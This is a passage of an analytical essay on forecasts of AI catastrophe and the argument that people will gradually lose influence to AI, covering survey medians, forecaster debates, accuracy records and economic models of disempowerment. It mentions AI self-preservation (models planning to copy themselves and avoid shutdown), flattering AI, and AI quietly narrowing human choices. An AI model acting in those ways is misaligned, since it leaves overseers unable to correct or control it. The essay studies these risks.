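The preceding wave of the survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), respondents estimated the probability that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years. The source for the median forecasts that don't assume a scenario is Insider.gr, a Greek news site that summarized a Bloomberg article on the survey.

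| Median probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no scenario | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold, which is correct for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the ratio is more than twelve, but both probabilities are so small that few people can confidently tell them apart. Compared with the forecasts that assume no scenario, rapid progress only about doubles the experts' estimate of the risk by 2100.

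LEAP's 10% for rapid progress isn't comparable to the 10% median in AI Impacts' latest survey. AI Impacts' figure has no deadline and includes disempowerment without any deaths, which LEAP's leaves out, while LEAP's includes disasters that almost nine people in ten survive. Any sudden extinction would also count as a catastrophe in LEAP's question, so a consistent panelist can't give it a higher probability than catastrophe overall.

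Panelists also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. These shares depend on which catastrophes are attributed to AI, which is unclear in cases such as a general launching missiles because an AI system misread a radar image. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated nuclear war and pandemics as separate dangers.

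Forecasters gave much higher probabilities to a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

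The group most confident that AI will cause a serious accident is also the most confident that it will do good. In a survey wave a few weeks earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 69.8% of superforecasters, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next twenty years. The two forecasts are consistent, because 50 deaths in 24 years would be a small harm compared with the benefit of curing malaria.

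The question on authoritarian rule, which comes closer to people's standing, concerns how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index currently puts two, China and Russia, in that class. With no scenario assumed, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expect about the same number in 2040. Under rapid progress, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance of four or more, with two of today's eight large democracies becoming authoritarian, and a 5% chance of five or more. That forecast is startling because the index has a class of "hybrid regimes" between democracies and authoritarian states, so a country such as Italy or India would have to drop below that middle class within 14 years. Panelists who predicted higher numbers argued that AI would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

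### Forecasts for five years after AGI

Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and make forecasts, has questions about what will happen after AGI arrives. The user will_aldred wrote two of them in 2024. *Five years after AGI, how happy will people be?* had a combined forecast of 5.18 from 47 people in early November 2025. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* had a combined forecast of 2% from 142 people in late October 2025. Both forecasts are about a year old and predate almost everything that alarmed people in 2026.

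The forecast of 5.18 is slightly below the 2025 world average of 5.44, but this doesn't clearly show that forecasters expect AGI to make people less happy. The two numbers are comparable only if both are population-weighted averages of answers to the same question. The score alone isn't enough to establish this, because a score a little above 5 is plausible for the Cantril ladder, for an ordinary life satisfaction question, or for an average that counts Iceland as much as India. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) warns that researchers had not used recent worldwide data to establish whether the ladder and ordinary life satisfaction questions give comparable results. Even if the scales match exactly, the difference is small next to the forecasters' uncertainty, since 5.44 is well inside the range of 4.51 to 6.58 that Metaculus gave with its forecast.

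Metaculus forecasters seem more worried about extinction than LEAP's experts. If AGI arrived in 2030, the Metaculus forecast would mean a 2% chance of extinction by 2035. That falls between the risks LEAP's experts gave under rapid progress, which were 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, but the experts were forecasting the death of a tenth of humanity, which should be considerably more likely than the death of everyone. The true difference might be larger still, because Metaculus forecasters who care about their score have a reason to answer low. A forecaster who says 50% loses points if people survive and won't be alive to benefit from any points if they don't.

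The two groups also disagree about how powerful AGI would be. Metaculus forecasters gave a 65% chance that a radical life extension treatment will be widely available five years after AGI. If such a treatment worked and most Americans took it, a life expectancy of 95 in 2100 would be surprisingly low. LEAP's median expert evidently thinks machines that outperform people at nearly everything would still take decades to change how long people live.

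### Whether lost agency would lower the score

The woman described earlier, who let an AI assistant run her affairs, lost agency but would still rate her life eight out of ten. Whether real people who lost agency would rate their lives as highly depends partly on how well they adapt.

People often adapt to large changes. In a 1978 study, the psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with a control group. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls. The accident victims were less happy, but not by as much as most people would guess. The sample was small, and Brickman's team questioned people only once, so the study couldn't show that anyone had adapted.

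In a large German survey that followed the same people for years, those who lost their jobs became less satisfied with their lives, and on average they had not fully recovered even after finding new ones. People who lose their jobs lose a role that others relied on as well as their pay, so this suggests that life satisfaction can reflect a loss of standing.

But another German study, by the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, found that long-term unemployed people became markedly more satisfied when they officially retired, although they had no job before or after. Their explanation was that nobody expects a pensioner to work. If unemployment hurts partly because one's neighbours have jobs, it might hurt much less when AGI has taken the neighbours' jobs too. The average score could then stay at 5.5 even though everyone had lost standing.

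Some evidence suggests that people's life satisfaction scores reflect control over their lives. Loewi (2024) found that measures of self-determination and political power are among the national characteristics that best predict life satisfaction, along with health, education and money. But countries where people have little power also tend to be badly run in other ways, which makes the effect of power hard to isolate. AGI might give people excellent hospitals but no influence, and there are few countries like that to learn from.

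A gradual loss would also be hard for people to notice, unlike the sudden loss of a job. Someone who grows up with an assistant that handles every contract and every dispute with a landlord would never have learned to handle them herself, and would have nothing to compare her life with.

How much people would want to be paid to give up AI is also an imperfect measure of its benefit. In the wave on benefits, the median expert estimated that American chatbot users would on average want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. Much of that may be a gain in welfare, but people who can no longer manage without AI would also demand more to give it up, so the figure would rise as they lost agency.

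A broader index of flourishing would measure more than a single score. MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) describes a survey of 1,025 Americans that used an index covering health, relationships and character, and 79% of them said AI's influence on their lives so far had been positive. These answers are still self-reports, and someone whose assistant has taken over her decisions without her noticing may sincerely say it has helped her a great deal.

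LEAP's question about authoritarian rule is probably a better guide to standing than its question about life satisfaction, because a country that stops holding real elections should fall on a democracy index even if its citizens are content.

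## A debate between worried and sceptical forecasters, and forecasters' track record

Before it set up LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute ran two studies in which people who disagreed about AI tried to change each other's minds. The larger was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, with incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate.

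The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. These forecasts are dated, since the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' views closer. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI extinction and had no time to absorb them because they had a dozen other questions to answer. The institute designed its second study partly to test that explanation.

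### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would move one side towards the other. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and others who had researched the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organizers started from names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Because the organizers chose people who disagreed, the study can't show how common either view is, but it can show whether time and good arguments lead such people to agree.

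The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from Open Philanthropy, DeepMind and a British government research agency. Everyone debated on a private forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other group to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

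They were forecasting "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. The definition is much narrower than the one in AI Impacts' surveys because it excludes a future in which billions of people live under the control of machines.

| | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
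|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The worried group's median forecast fell by five points, but little of the drop was due to the sceptics' arguments. Six of the 11 lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another cut their forecast of catastrophe from 65% to 55% without becoming more optimistic about humanity's standing, because they gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive.

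Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, the sceptics' account of the case for worry closely matched the worried group's own, and vice versa. Alexander's explanation looks much weaker after 80 hours of study, though people can summarize an argument without appreciating its strength.

The two groups seem to have started from different assumptions about what happens if nobody does anything special. Many sceptics thought that extinction requires several things to go wrong, while many of the worried thought that survival requires several things to go right. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction takes four steps, each with a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The risk is then under 1% (0.3⁴). But if survival takes three steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones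 have happened, the risk is about 49% (1 − 0.8³). Facts about current AI models don't settle which starting assumption is right.

### What a crux is worth

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into questions, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. Each participant gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and a forecast of existential catastrophe if it was. The forecast for a no follows from these. Let *P* be a person's present forecast, *c* the probability of a yes, *Y* the forecast after a yes and *N* the forecast after a no. The present forecast has to be the weighted average of the other two:

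P = c × Y + (1 − c) × N

so

N = (P − c × Y) ÷ (1 − c)

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a sceptic and a worried participant, whom they call Blake and Yael. The question reduced this pair's disagreement by the median amount among the 121 possible pairs.

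| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The question's value to a forecaster is how much they expect the answer to change their forecast. Yael's forecast would rise by 7.6 points after a yes and fall by 3.5 after a no, for an average change of 4.8 points, weighted by the probability of each answer. Blake's average change is less than 0.01 points.

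To find its value to the pair, one needs a single probability of a yes. Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two people's odds (the square root of one multiplied by the other), which works out at 22.2%. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

So one of the best questions they found would narrow a gap of nearly 23 points by about one point. Their own figure is slightly higher, 1.2 points or about 5% of the disagreement, because they measure it on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities.

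The gap is expected to narrow by that one point only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely a yes is. If both had given it a 31.5% chance, Yael's expected forecast would be today's 22.9%, and the gap would not be expected to shrink. The expected narrowing comes from the possibility that Yael is too confident of a yes and that years will pass without the dangerous abilities appearing, since a yes would push their forecasts further apart.

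A yes would affect the median sceptic more than Blake, raising the sceptic's forecast tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But the median sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance. Anyone who starts at 0.1% must expect small changes, because a 10% chance of moving to 1% would already account for the whole 0.1%.

For each group, the most valuable question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most if the typical superforecaster came to put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or more. The worried would learn most if at least three of five named safety researchers, including Neel Nanda, halved their estimates, but that news wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate at all. It can be reasonable, though it looks tribal, to think that if people whose judgment you trust have changed their minds, they have probably seen something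 that would convince you too.

People's predictions of how events would change their forecasts are unreliable, though. One question concerned two AI disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, worried participants gave a median 37% chance of existential catastrophe if both disasters happened. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, which is lower than the group's forecast without any disasters, presumably because some participants expected a disaster to frighten governments into acting. Worried participants also mostly predicted that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, but several later lowered them because of political attention to AI.

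The 22 participants also disagreed about whether an economic boom would be a good sign. If the world economy grew by at least 15% in a single year by 2070, ten said they would raise their forecast of catastrophe, eight said they would lower it and four said they would leave it unchanged. A worried participant called Vincent would put the risk at 60% after such a boom, because AI able to cause it would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Another, Stella, would lower her forecast to 1%. The question counted only production under human control, so she reasoned that such growth would mean people had learned to control very powerful AI. It is therefore hard to infer much about how dangerous someone thinks AI is from whether they expect it to create great wealth.

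### Forecasts for the next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider set of harms over a much longer period. These were extinction caused by AI, a fall of more than half in the human population, and very low well-being, meaning that the median country scored below 4 out of 10 for life evaluation. (Bolivia, the median country in 2020–2022, scored 5.7.)

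| Median probability of severe harm from AI | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

Over the whole thousand years, the sceptics gave severe harm a 30% chance and the worried group gave it 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues get these totals by subtracting the last row from 100%. Adding the medians for the three periods, which can give a different total, comes to about 39% for both groups, so the groups are close by either method.

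Two changes brought the groups closer together. The first was widening the definition of harm beyond extinction, which raised the sceptics' estimate from roughly one in a thousand to 7.6% by 2100. Nearly all of the increase came from futures in which people survive but have very low well-being. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance that people would cause this by using AI to do great harm, for instance by building a worldwide surveillance state, and a 2.5% chance that it would happen without anyone intending it. The sceptics were more pessimistic about how survivors would live than the worried group, whose medians for these outcomes were 2% and 1%. The worried group's total estimate also rose, so the groups still differ by about 27 percentage points on the risk before 2100, although the ratio between their estimates fell from more than 100 to under 5.

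The rest of the increase came from lengthening the period, since even a risk of one in 2,800 each year adds up to about 30% over a thousand years. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. But the sceptics thought AI would take far longer to become dangerous. They expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, and they gave a 20% chance to a decision not to use the technology widely.

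The groups differed similarly on when they expect AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future and hold at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, though three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The typical member of both groups therefore expects people to lose their standing and control eventually. Displacement alone doesn't count towards the 30% or 40%, because a powerless population with a life evaluation of 6 would not meet the definition of severe harm, and some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad.

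The worried group was also more hopeful about very good outcomes. It gave a median probability of 38% that by 2100 powerful AI would be in use and well-being in the median country would be above 8 out of 10, compared with 13.5% for the sceptics. The worried forecasters thought a very good century and a very bad one were about equally likely, while the sceptics expected something more ordinary.

The agreement on 30% to 40% does not confirm that the figure is right. Each median comes from about 11 people who were chosen for their views, and many of them stressed that they had little confidence in forecasts so far ahead. The two groups also reached similar totals from incompatible views about timing. The worried forecasters expect nearly all the danger to fall within the lifetimes of people born today, while the sceptics expect most of it after 2100.

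### How accurate the forecasters were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on those questions. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

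| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In the tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would win Olympiad gold in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Most of LEAP's panelists have since underestimated AI test scores too.

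Across all 38 questions, though, experts answering in their own fields were no more accurate than superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts' lead on AI didn't carry over partly because they expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, and in green technology change was slower than either group predicted. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts' better record on AI may therefore owe as much to a general expectation of rapid progress as to special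 insight.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than a typical individual by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen, and a rule that always predicts no change scores well until a catastrophe occurs.

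As a group, the experts were less wrong about AI progress and also expected more harm from it, giving higher probabilities to both the test results and extinction. But this compares only two groups, which differ in many other ways. Among individuals, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy and forecasts of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. The accuracy scores covered weapons and climate as well as AI, so this result doesn't rule out a link between worry and accuracy on AI alone.

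There is little evidence that anyone can forecast technological change over many decades. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a forecasting competition as evidence of superforecasters' skill, but its questions were open for an average of 214 days. They also cite research by Philip Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some political questions over 25 years, but were much less accurate than over two years or less.

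Short-range AI questions are also mostly about what machines can do. Someone who correctly predicted a mathematics score in 2025 has shown a useful feel for the pace of research, but hasn't shown that they can predict whether governments would control a dangerous system or whether people would let software run their lives. The sceptics in the collaboration already expected very capable AI this century. Learning that it is coming sooner should make them more worried about timing, but it doesn't address their doubts that such AI would try to kill everyone or could succeed.

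The absence of a catastrophe so far is also almost no evidence about which group is right. A 20% risk by 2100, spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, is about 0.3% a year, so even if the worried group was right, there was a 99% chance of three years without a catastrophe. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should have raised their probability for the sceptics from 50% to only about 50.2%.

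The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The collaboration's questions about AI disasters and dangerous abilities resolve around the same time, and will test forecasts of harm better than another round of exam scores would.

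## The argument that people will gradually lose influence

Both groups in the 2023 collaboration expected AI to eventually displace people as the main force shaping the future. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest explanation of how this could happen without a machine ever seizing power. They argue that people will lose influence as AI takes over what others need them for, and that this could end in permanent disempowerment even though nobody planned it.

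### How people would lose influence

Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well today, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that none of these systems can run without people. A government that let its population starve would soon have no tax revenue or soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

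About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, their wages disappear. Unless people get money in some other way, companies then have less reason to make what people want.

Ideas have also needed people to spread them. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear as their community loses out to more successful ones, which has limited the damage that bad ideas can do. If AI systems write, recommend and even read most of what circulates, a harmful ideology could keep spreading even if the communities that held it failed.

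States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the police might refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated police wouldn't refuse, and good enough surveillance could stop the crowd from gathering.

Losses in one area would speed up losses in the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more of them. Government support for everyone who has lost their wages could also backfire, because people would come to depend on the government when it no longer needed them. By the time they want to reverse the process, they may have lost the skills, bargaining power and understanding they would need. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks progress in robotics, told CBS News that AI could take over "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do" (*The AI doom scenario you've never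 heard of*).

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss of influence. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in government. In absolute disempowerment, people can't reliably get food, land or energy, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction.

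### A state that lives on AI profits

This table illustrates the argument about taxes using an invented country that taxes both wages and profits at 30%. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax on profits | 120 | 540 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |

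Suppose a school programme costs $15 billion a year and raises wages by 10%. Before AI, it brings in $18 billion in extra wage tax and pays for itself. After AI, it brings in $6 billion, so a finance minister who looks only at the budget will close it. Before AI, a month-long general strike would stop nearly all production and cost the state $25 billion, or 8% of its annual revenue. If AI-run firms keep operating during the strike, it costs the state about $5 billion, or less than 1%.

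Take-home pay in this country has fallen by $280 billion, but tax revenue has risen by $300 billion, so the government could replace all the lost pay and nobody has to be poor. But people now receive from the government money they used to earn, and they have little to withhold if the payments stop. They can still vote, and as long as elections are real, a government that stopped paying would probably lose the next one.

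### What oil states can show

Kulveit told CBS News that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for taxes. Drago and Laine (2025) make the comparison between oil and AGI central to their case in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that AGI will remove powerful organizations' incentive to invest in ordinary people, just as oil has in some countries.

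The research on oil is less clear than this suggests. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Many of the Gulf monarchies were already monarchies when they found oil, so part of the pattern may predate oil.

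Norway is the best-known exception. It was a stable democracy long before it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one. This is encouraging for countries that have strong institutions before the AI money arrives. But Norway also taxes its people heavily, and most adults there have jobs, so its example doesn't show whether a democracy would survive if the state needed nothing from its people.

Even the most oil-dependent governments need soldiers, doctors and clerks, although some hire many from abroad. AI could do these jobs, so a state that got its revenue from AI might need its citizens even less than Saudi Arabia does. But a ruler can easily seize an oil field, which can't leave the country, while AI-run firms might have millions of shareholders and could move some of their business elsewhere.

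*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes too far in claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where rulers have shared much of the money while keeping most of the power. The Gulf states are better evidence that people can lack influence and still live comfortably. The paper proposes taxing AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. This timing makes sense, since voters can probably get more while the state still needs them.

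### Does AI replace nearly all valued work?

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could do the new tasks too. The economist Dani Rodrik used to believe that judgment and imagination would remain human. In *Humanity may be experiencing the five stages of AI grief*, he describes asking a chatbot for ways to address a shortage of home care workers in the United States. It produced a detailed policy memo with costs, and added a political strategy he hadn't asked for. This is one economist's impression of one kind of work, but it counts against the idea that policy advice is safe from automation.

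A common objection is that some tasks will still need people. *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay* cites Stanford research in which these "weak links" make AI accelerate the economy remarkably slowly. If every product needs one step that only people can do, that step limits production and the people who can do it become valuable. This would delay the loss of influence, perhaps by decades, but not necessarily for everyone. If the economy needed only 50,000 specialists, they would have enormous influence while everyone else had none.

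Wages may give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified path, based on economic simulations, in which wages rise while AI makes people more productive, then collapse before automation is complete. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains how wages could fall below what people need to live on while the economy booms. If AI workers multiply faster than factories and other physical capital, each extra worker adds less output, which lowers pay for humans too.

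### Does competition punish those who keep people?

CBS News gives the example of a hammer factory whose owner likes her staff and has known their families for years. When a competitor buys robots that make cheaper hammers, she has to sack everyone or go out of business. This seems right for hammers but is less convincing for live music or childcare, where many customers want a person, and for industries in which the law requires one.

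The change could also be abrupt. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which firms choose how to combine people and AI. In one case, firms mix the two and gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. In the other, each firm is either all human or all machine, and a small improvement in AI can wipe out the human firms at once. Mixed firms could also weaken human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the teams win but their work reflects human values less well, the economy could drift away from those values while many people still have jobs.

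### Does influence depend on being needed?

Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their populations because they needed taxes and soldiers. But pensioners are an obvious counterexample. Few governments need their labour, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to anger them. Votes, habits and a sense of fairness evidently also influence governments.

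However, pensioners live among people who work. They have children with jobs, most once had jobs themselves, and the workers expect to be old one day. Nobody knows whether a whole population of pensioners would keep its influence for a century. This assumption is probably the hardest of the five to test, because every society so far has needed its people.

### Do property and votes hold?

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, accepts that wages could vanish but doesn't see why people as a whole would lose economic power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that people own the capital, so they would receive the income from it, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, governments could tax them at more than 50%. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal structure along these lines, in which AI agents operate through corporations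 with human owners.

Kulveit replied in a comment on Davidson's essay that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but people who live entirely on investments or benefits have no wages to fall back on. He also doubted that formal power would continue to bring real power. British officials, for example, still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends the money. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power smoothly or subtly, since Charles I was beheaded. That objection is fair, but the landed aristocracy is a better example. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the blogger Beren Millidge, who notes that English landowners were in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

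Davidson's objection is strongest for people who own a lot of capital. He agrees that most people own little and that the state may stop serving them, but he calls this a concentration of power among a small group rather than a gradual loss of human influence. That distinction matters little to people who own no shares.

He also thinks AI could represent people's interests, for example if everyone had an honest assistant that read the bills before parliament and argued on its owner's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues propose something similar. Much depends on whose wishes the AI carries out. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the institution, and the people nominally in charge to end up merely approving its decisions. Davidson asks why those people wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals. But even a perfectly loyal assistant can only tell a citizen what to demand, and can't make the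 government comply.

### Does coordination fail?

If people can see that they are losing influence, they might agree to stop. Davidson thinks the leaders of a few governments and AI companies could reach such an agreement, because they are few, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could warn them honestly about where they are heading. He thinks all humans losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a few people seizing extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

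Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. In his story, about 20 leading companies compete, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. Governments can't make a deal because neither side will let the other inspect its AI systems, for fear of giving away secrets. He found this story more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

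Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, but people have often organized against changes they disliked. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but mostly expect it to lose to economic and military pressure. Jedlička is surely right that this isn't inevitable. But his alternative isn't very comforting, because he expects major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives. Such a conflict could restore people's influence, or it could bring in a government that uses AI to crush its opponents.

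Davidson argues that a slow process should at least leave time to respond, but how much time is disputed. Drago expects the outcome to become fixed one to five years after AI that outperforms people at most economic activity becomes widely available.

### Which assumptions the forecast needs

The forecast assumes that AGI will replace people in nearly all valued work, since people who are still needed can bargain. It also assumes that people's influence depends on being needed. If it doesn't, people who lose their jobs would lose income and perhaps purpose, but not control of their future. Finally, it assumes that rights and ownership will not last, since otherwise voters could give everyone a lasting share of the profits.

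Competition and failed coordination are necessary only for the claim that everybody, including presidents and billionaires, will lose influence. For most people to lose it, those at the top only have to prefer cheap machines and not care enough about everyone else. If each of the five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be 33% (0.8⁵), but the chance that the three needed for this narrower forecast hold would be 51% (0.8³). The assumptions are actually related, so these figures only illustrate why it is safer to predict that most people will lose influence than that all of humanity will.

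### Measuring the loss

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws become. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) look directly at who can decide. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a matter if its members agree, and it is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. They propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

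A planning committee of five people that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten coalitions is entirely human. If they take a third seat, none is, and the AI systems can decide without any human vote. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. In disenfranchisement, the city abolishes seats that people used to hold.

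They also describe agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that people get to choose from. If software narrows 40 building designs to three before an all-human committee meets, someone who only counted votes would notice nothing wrong. In an interview republished as Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux says that losing influence this way might even feel like a relief, because decisions would seem easier. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. Few overrides could also mean that the recommendations are good, so someone would need to check their quality independently.

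In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the loss of agency ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a military junta or a group of machines, so it matters who its members are. It also matters whether people could regain their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency from 0 to 1, but treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their agency. A low score in 2040 would be alarming, but would not by itself show that the loss was permanent.

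### When losing influence would make AGI a net negative

People can lose influence without becoming unhappy. If their share of the economy fell from 100% to 5% while the economy grew fiftyfold, they would have two and a half times as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues would still call this an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most of the world's resources towards its own goals. But they are comparing this outcome with the best future people could have had. Whether AGI is a net negative depends on how the outcome compares with a future without AGI, and many people would choose to be richer and have less say.

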